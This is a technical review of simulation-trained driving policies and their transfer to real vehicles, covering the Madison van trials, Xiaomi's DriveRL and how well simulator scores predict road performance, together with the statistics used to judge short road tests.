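Traffic rules vary between countries even where the roads look alike. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, whereas in Germany this requires a special sign. A simulator that penalises every crossing of the stop line at a red light teaches a policy to wait in both countries, which is safe but may surprise an American driver behind the car. At many residential junctions in Tartu, drivers must yield to traffic from the right. No stop line marks this duty, so a policy has to learn it in some other way.

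Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about transfer between countries. Their agent trained to imitate recorded driving in Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of simulated Singapore scenes. An agent trained on Singapore recordings reached its goal in only 55 per cent, so the change of city accounts for about 13 percentage points of the failure rate, and most of the failures occurred because the agents were weak in general. To test whether driving on the left was the main problem, the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, which raised the success rate by less than 2 points.

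Road layout seems to have mattered more than driving side. The Boston policy left the road in 36 per cent of the scenes, in some cases because Singapore's lanes are narrower. After self-play on the Singapore map, that fell to 0.9 per cent. Self-play on the Boston map helped much less. Driving-side errors also occurred. In one scene, two cars drifted to their right, as they would in Boston, and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds.

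Wu and colleagues found no such penalty when they moved a policy trained only on American maps to Singapore. This may be partly because their reward penalises driving against a lane's direction, which applies on either side of the road. Wang and colleagues' reward covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road. Their policy could still learn to keep left during self-play, because the other cars were driving on the left and a car on the right would meet them head-on.

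Self-play on a local map can therefore teach a rule that is built into the map's lanes, but it may not teach who has priority. Most offences affect neither the reward nor the success rate, so a policy with a success rate above 90 per cent in simulated Singapore may still break Singapore's traffic law.

Giving a model the rules in words may not be enough either. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models on the traffic rules of different countries. The models often recognised the scene correctly but failed to apply the local rule. Further training with the rules supplied reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

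Habits that no law records are even harder to capture. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) moved simulated pedestrians to a place where cars drove more slowly and yielded more readily. The pedestrians had few dangerous encounters from the start, and their behaviour changed markedly with further training. Because the new traffic was easier, this does not show what would happen to pedestrians who expect cars to stop in a town where they don't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map cannot capture unwritten habits. Their realism test compares the cars' movements with those of local drivers, but it does not directly assess horn use or the gestures drivers use to let others go first.

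## Simulation-trained policies on real vehicles: what was measured

On December 23, 2025, an electric Ford E-Transit van drove itself through three staged situations on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. A policy trained only in CARLA chose its path and speed. *Sim2Real-AD*, the paper on these trials, reports success rates for each stage between perfect simulated input and the real street, showing how each change affected performance.

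The original policy took as input a bird's-eye view (BEV) drawn from the simulator's exact data, and its steering commands suited one simulated car. A real van has no such view and steers differently, so the researchers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had to replace both the input and the steering commands.

### From the camera image to the steering wheel

The van's policy used one front camera. A segmentation network pretrained on street photographs first labels the image. The program then projects the labels onto the ground by inverse perspective mapping, which assumes a flat road. If the camera is at height *h* and looks straight ahead, a pixel at an angle *φ* below the horizon shows a piece of road at distance

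$$z = \frac{h}{\tan\varphi}$$

The van's camera is 1.7 m above the road, so a pixel 9.6 degrees below the horizon shows a point on the road 10 m ahead. The formula misplaces anything above the road surface. A bumper 0.5 m high on a car 10 m away appears 6.8 degrees below the horizon, so the formula places it 14.2 m away. The program therefore calculates each vehicle's position from the bottom edge of its outline, where the tyres touch the road.

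The resulting picture covers an area of 20 × 20 m with 192 × 192 cells and has 14 layers for different types of object. In 200 simulated frames, the projected road filled 51 per cent of the picture, while the true share was 31 per cent. The overlap between projected and true road was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. On the real van, though, the projected road was steady, with an overlap of 0.94 between consecutive frames.

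The policy now outputs a path curvature and a speed instead of setting the steering directly. A conventional controller handles the throttle and brake, and the bicycle model converts the curvature into a steering angle for the van's wheelbase. Without this conversion, the raw steering command that takes CARLA's default car around a bend with a 20 m radius would have sent the van along a curve with a radius of about 47 m.

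Changing the input and the output at the same time made training unstable, so the researchers split it into two phases. For the first million steps, the policy trained on the new commands with exact BEV pictures. For another 500,000 steps, it kept the commands but received pictures projected from simulated camera images. At 20 steps per second, the two phases total about 21 hours of driving, all in CARLA's Town 2. Part of the reward came from vision-language models, which scored how well the scene matched descriptions such as "clear road". When a detector found a hazard, a larger model chose a description of it, and the reward fell if the car kept going. During the road trials, the researchers ran these models alongside the policy for analysis only, and the models did not affect the driving.

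Preparing the van took about 35 minutes, including 15 to calibrate the camera and 10 to tune the speed controller. The researchers also measured the camera's height and looked up the van's wheelbase and maximum steering angle. The policy needed no real-world training data, but the researchers had to drive the route once by hand to record 47 waypoints.

### What the changes cost in simulation

The table shows how the policy did on ten test routes in its training town:

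| Input and commands | Successful drives | Collisions per drive | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact BEV, original commands | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |
| Exact BEV, curvature and speed | 37% | 0.30 | 118 m |
| Projected BEV, curvature and speed, two-phase training | 27% | 0.30 | 100 m |
| Projected BEV given to the original policy | 20% | 0.20 | 84 m |

Only the version in the third row can drive the van, and its success rate is less than half the original. Its lead over the unadapted policy in the last row is weak evidence for the method, because it succeeded in 8 of 30 drives, compared with what works out to 6 of 30, and collided more often. The researchers also trained only one policy of this kind, so the spread they report does not include differences between training runs.

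In four other CARLA towns, the original and adapted policies each succeeded in at most 10 per cent of drives. Exact input didn't help there, so the camera cannot be the main cause of the failures. The researchers attribute them to training in a single town, which seems right.

*Sim2Real-AD* also derives a lower limit for the return on the real road. It starts from the return in simulation and subtracts terms for labelling errors, control errors and the remaining difference *δ* between simulated and real observations. The last term is

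$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward per step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, the denominator multiplies *δ* by 2,500. The whole return can only lie between −50 and +50 times *R*ₘₐₓ, so a difference of 2 per cent between the two distributions of observations already uses up the entire range. Real and simulated pictures very probably differ by more than that. The formula names the sources of error, but it does not guarantee that the van will drive well.

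### Twenty trials of each situation

The researchers tested two policies on the van. They had trained the second, VLM-RL, without the extra reward for hazards. A trial counted as a success if the van finished the task in reasonable time without the safety driver stepping in. The table also gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true success rates compatible with each result:

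| Situation | With hazard reward | Interval | Without it | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

These are Wilson intervals. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* trials, the limits are

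$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The formula treats the trials as independent. But twenty passes of the same obstacle on the same winter day share the light, the road surface and the cone positions, so the intervals understate the uncertainty about another day or street.

The differences at the obstacle and the stop sign are too large to be chance. Both policies used the same camera projection and controller, so the policies themselves are the likely cause. It is less certain that the hazard reward made the difference, because each reward was again represented by a single trained policy. Settling that question would require training several policies with each reward, not running more road trials.

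The van also had a safety layer, which limited it to 15 km/h during these trials. The published control program brakes if an obstacle comes within a set distance, so the policy may not have caused every stop. But VLM-RL had the same safety layer, and the safety driver still had to step in at the stop sign in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 4 with the hazard reward.

### Why the van did better than the simulated car

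The policy succeeded in 27 per cent of simulated drives and 75 to 90 per cent of real ones, but the tasks were different, so these figures do not show that it drove better on real roads. In simulation, the car shared the town with 20 other cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. Running a red light ended 13 of the 30 simulated drives, whereas none of the three real situations involved a traffic light. Collisions ended another 9 simulated drives.

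A simulated drive also includes many tasks in a row, while each real trial included one. A car that completes each task 80 per cent of the time completes five in a row only 33 per cent of the time. The real van drove slowly too, at roughly 4 to 11 km/h, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

The real streets were single-lane and straight or gently curved, much like roads in the training town, so the researchers reasonably treat the road results as evidence that sensing and control transferred. They make no claim about unfamiliar road layouts. Performance collapsed in CARLA's other towns, which gives little reason to expect success at a large junction in Madison.

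### A bend that stopped every drive

Members of the same group later tried a sharper bend (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Keep or Roll Back?*). They tested two versions of ReCogDrive, a published policy that plans a path from camera images. The first had learned by imitation. The second was further trained by RL, with a simulator's score as the reward, which raised its score on 12,118 recorded scenes from 0.861 to 0.904. They wanted to find out whether a real vehicle would show the same gain.

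The two versions drove an electric van in pairs of back-to-back runs, in random order, at no more than 14 km/h. The safety driver did not know which version was in control. The main route was 144 m long and included a left-hand bend of about 55 degrees. The safety driver ended all 12 drives on this route in the first half of the bend because the planned path headed for the inner kerb.

The version with additional RL training drove farther in all six pairs, by 10.4 m on average. If the two versions were equally good, that would happen once in 64 times. The size of the gain is much less certain, since the group's interval runs from half the route worse to more than half the route better. Both versions completed every drive on a straight 60 m route, so a test on that route alone would have missed both the difference and the fault.

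### Reading a trial without incidents

Longer tests usually report distance instead of successes. If interventions occur at random at a rate of *λ* per km, the chance of driving *n* km without one is e^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* km, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per km. Wayve's 3 km without an intervention in 2018 are therefore compatible with up to one intervention per km. The 17.3 km that two cars drove at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich are compatible with up to one every 5.8 km. To show that a policy crashes less often than San Francisco's drivers, who crash once per 24,800 km, a developer would need about 74,000 km without a crash. A single crash would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

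The test driving also has to resemble the driving the policy will do later, so repeated laps of one quiet lane are not enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a software change can require new evidence, so the distance count may have to restart with each new version.

### DriveRL in dense traffic

The most ambitious road test comes from the carmaker Xiaomi, whose automated-driving team describes two policies in its September 2026 report on DriveZero. DriveRL, the policy that drove real cars, receives a list of road users and map elements. DriveZero plans from camera images and learned from DriveRL's driving.

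For the benchmark version, DriveRL trained in simulated worlds that started from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. The other cars followed either their recorded paths or the Intelligent Driver Model. A car that entered the recording late appeared only if the policy's car was within 5 m of the human driver's recorded position, so that it would not suddenly appear right in front of the policy's car. Up to 196,608 worlds ran in parallel on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. If every update used a full batch, the training totalled roughly 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving.

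The reward for each step is

$$r = h + (1-d)\left(g + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_k\right)$$

Here *h* is a penalty for serious events such as crashes, *d* is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores *q* cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, one very poor score makes the product low even if the other five are high. An episode has 110 steps, so flawless driving earns one point plus the bonus.

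The team writes that DriveRL learned without human demonstrations, and the policy never copied a human action. But during training, its two goal points came from places the recorded human driver later reached, so the recordings supplied the destinations as well as the streets.

DriveRL scored 94.3 out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 test with reactive traffic, slightly above TerraZero (94.2) and Gigaflow (93.8). On a harder set of scenes, it scored 89.2, compared with 75.2 for the rule-based planner PDM. An optional search that simulates up to 64 possible next actions for one second each raised its average score across six tests from 93.0 to 93.6.

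After training with additional simulated scenes, DriveZero, the camera policy, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans on recorded scenes. The human drivers scored 94.8. The humans did better on safety, with perfect marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, compared with 99.2 and 99.4 for DriveZero. DriveZero scored higher on progress, with 92.5 compared with 87.5, and some of the team's examples show human drivers waiting although the road was clear.

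For the real cars, Xiaomi retrained DriveRL on its own recordings and let copies of the policy drive some of the other vehicles in simulation. This self-play had helped little on nuPlan, where the test traffic follows a formula, but the team expects real drivers to react more like self-play traffic. The training data also included the imperfect output of real on-board perception systems, whereas most self-play research trains policies only on exact data. On the road, separate modules detected objects, drew a local map and supplied the route.

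The team reports that a small fleet has driven with DriveRL in real traffic, and describes a demonstration on a crowded city street. This shows that a policy trained this way can drive in dense traffic. The report doesn't give the distance, speed, number of cars or intervention rate (how often a person has to take over), so neither the Wilson formula nor the rule of three can be applied. Without the intervention rate, DriveRL can't be compared with the van in Madison or with a human driver.

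### Do simulator scores predict the road?

Short road trials would matter less if simulators reliably predicted road performance. The most favourable result comes from NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and compared each real drive with its simulated counterpart. The correlation was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

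They used this to get more out of a few real drives. Let *F* be a real measurement, *G* the simulated result for the same scene, and *G*′ the simulated results for *k* additional scenes. The estimate of average road performance is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where *β* sets the strength of the correction. In 138 real drives through junctions, the nearest vehicle was 10.6 m away on average. The simulator indicated that these junctions were somewhat roomier than 781 others, so the corrected estimate fell to 9.6 m. To be equally precise without simulation, the team would have needed 807 real drives.

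The correlation compares scenes driven by the same policy. A crowded junction produces small gaps both in the simulator and on the street, whichever policy is driving. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, which is what a developer needs when choosing between two. Averages are also poor evidence about rare crashes. The method worked poorly for a walking robot trained by RL, where the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07 before a learned correction raised it to 0.62.

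*Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (Buitenweg, 2025) compared policies on small Duckiebot robots. Eight of the policies had trained in CARLA on colour images, and all eight completed every lap there. On a real miniature track, each completed between 0 and 80 per cent of its ten trials. Because every policy had a perfect score in CARLA, those scores could not predict which would fail on the real track. Results from Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator that resembles the real track, were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.80 with the real-track results.

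That figure depends heavily on the best policy, which completed 75 per cent of laps in the simple simulator and 80 per cent on the track. Among the other seven policies, the correlation is about 0.53. With grey images, the correlation was lower still, at 0.41. Buitenweg concludes that the simple simulator is useful for screening policies but cannot replace real tests. The result also suggests that a simulator's resemblance to the test site matters more than its visual detail.

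Simulator scores had a mixed record of predicting how well policies drove full-size cars. In the Volkswagen tests, they were little help in predicting which of the better policies would drive well, and in the Simrod tests, the policy with the best simulated result did badly on the real car. Scores from recorded drives are easier to obtain but have predicted real driving no better. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes weighting each steering or pedal error by the network's uncertainty. In real driving, this weighted error was the best predictor of the success rate, but the unweighted error better predicted the overall driving score in everyday traffic.

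Huang and colleagues and the Xiaomi team both rely on NAVSIM scores, which researchers have checked mainly against another simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and a closed-loop benchmark across eight systems. The progress part of the score had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results, but the collision part reached only 0.45. Very cautious systems scored well on NAVSIM but ran out of time in closed loop.

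Another way to check a simulator is to stage the failures it finds. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did this on a track with a car running Baidu Apollo. Of eight track runs of two scenarios that had failed in simulation, five were also unsafe. In one, the car braked for a hesitating pedestrian dummy, then kept inching forward and hit it. Of the runs that were rated safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track.

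A simulated failure was well worth investigating, although eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate between 31 and 86 per cent. The simulator's individual distances were less reliable. In one run of a scenario that had been safe in simulation, the real car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in the simulator.

Driving software that works can also fail in an ordinary simulator. In the *Cam2Sim* tests, the software never completed the scenario in ordinary CARLA. With images rebuilt from real footage, it completed every run and stayed closer to the real car's path.

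Comparison with a real vehicle can expose errors in the simulator itself. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to pick relatively safe conditions for a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the way it is moving. It then measured a real vehicle under matching conditions. Comparing the two sets of data revealed a problem that neither revealed alone. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because more sideways acceleration makes a real car roll more.

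Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensing can show that simulated images look realistic without showing that the car would behave the same way in simulation and on a real road.

### Company use: training and testing

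Companies use simulators both to train policies and to test them, and success in one role does not carry over to the other. NVIDIA's experiment used the simulator only to test the driving policy, not to change it. Waymo's replay of 72 accidents was also a test. comma.ai trained its policies in simulators and then gave them to 500 users.

*X-World 1.6* (2026), a simulator that generates video for several cameras, is used for both testing and training. In testing, the simulation starts from a recorded moment shortly before a known failure and the policy drives from there, so developers can check whether it still fails. In training, reinforcement learning changes the policy while the generated world stays fixed. Internal road testers noticed better driving after this training, but the paper gives no measurements from the road.

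Xiaomi also trains policies in generated video. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), this further training reduced collisions and raised the completion rate across 1,000 simulated test scenes. These scenes were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training scenes and were apparently generated by the same video model. If that model renders braking cars incorrectly, the policy can adapt to the error in training and score better in the test because of it.

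In the simulation part of their study, Huang and colleagues found that a developer's own test scenes can be misleading. They trained policies on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In one set of runs, further training raised the score on the developers' evaluation scenes by about 0.05 but lowered it by 0.08 to 0.11 in Boston. Most of the loss also appeared in unused recordings from the training cities. Even with perfectly accurate scoring, the developers would have kept 8 of the 15 retrained policies. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whether to keep a policy by testing it on data that the training process never uses, and eventually on a real vehicle.

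### The trials side by side

The table lists trials in which a policy trained at least partly in simulation controlled a real vehicle. One entry, from *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Li and Okhrin, 2023), is another Duckiebot experiment. The agent trained on a simple circular track and received lane positions from a separate perception module, much as the Madison van received projected pictures. On real robots, it drove up to 65 per cent faster than a conventional controller.

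No policy in the table was trained in a town converted from OpenStreetMap. The Gelnhausen agent drove only in simulation, as has the Tartu policy so far. The best-documented trials were slow, short or free of traffic, and most trials in ordinary traffic have no reported intervention rate.

| Trial | Simulator | Map source | Vehicle | Speed | Traffic | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
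| Wayve, 2018 | simulated images with image translation | invented country roads | car | 10 km/h | none | no intervention in 3 km on one lane |
| Osiński and colleagues, 2019 | CARLA | CARLA towns and added maps | Volkswagen | 15–30 km/h | real | basic model drove very well on nine short routes |
| Voogd and colleagues, 2022 | detailed vehicle model | simulated and recorded paths | Simrod | – | none | 35 cm average distance from the path |
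| So and colleagues, 2022 | Unity | invented landscapes | off-road vehicle | – | none | steered round a rock |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025 | bicycle model | random paths | car | up to 40 km/h | none | 2.9 cm average sideways gap to the virtual car |
| comma.ai, 2025 | redrawn or generated video | recorded drives | users' cars | set by cruise control | real | in use for 48 and 52% of the distance, supervised |
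| *Sim2Real-AD*, trials in 2025 | CARLA | CARLA Town 2 | Ford van | up to 15 km/h | staged | 18, 16 and 15 successes in 20 trials each |
| *MILER*, 2026 | bicycle model | – | two cars | up to 33.6 km/h | obstacles only | no intervention in 17.3 km |
| Amano and Azumi, 2026 | AWSIM | lidar scan of a corridor | wheelchair | 1 km/h | cardboard box | avoided the box in every trial |
| University of Michigan, 2026 | – | – | car at Mcity | – | – | safety performance up by as much as 90% |
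| Xiaomi's DriveRL, 2026 | worlds started from recordings | Xiaomi's recorded drives | small fleet | – | dense, real | drove in closed loop, no intervention rate |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | NAVSIM | recorded drives | electric van | up to 14 km/h | – | 0 of 12 drives completed the left-hand bend |
| *X-World 1.6*, 2026 | generated video | recorded drives | test cars | – | – | testers noticed improvements, no figures |
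| Li and Okhrin, 2023 | Gazebo | circular track | three Duckiebots | – | none in the lane-following test | one infraction |
| Buitenweg, 2025 | CARLA | CARLA Town 2 | Duckiebot | – | none | 0–80% of trials completed with colour images |
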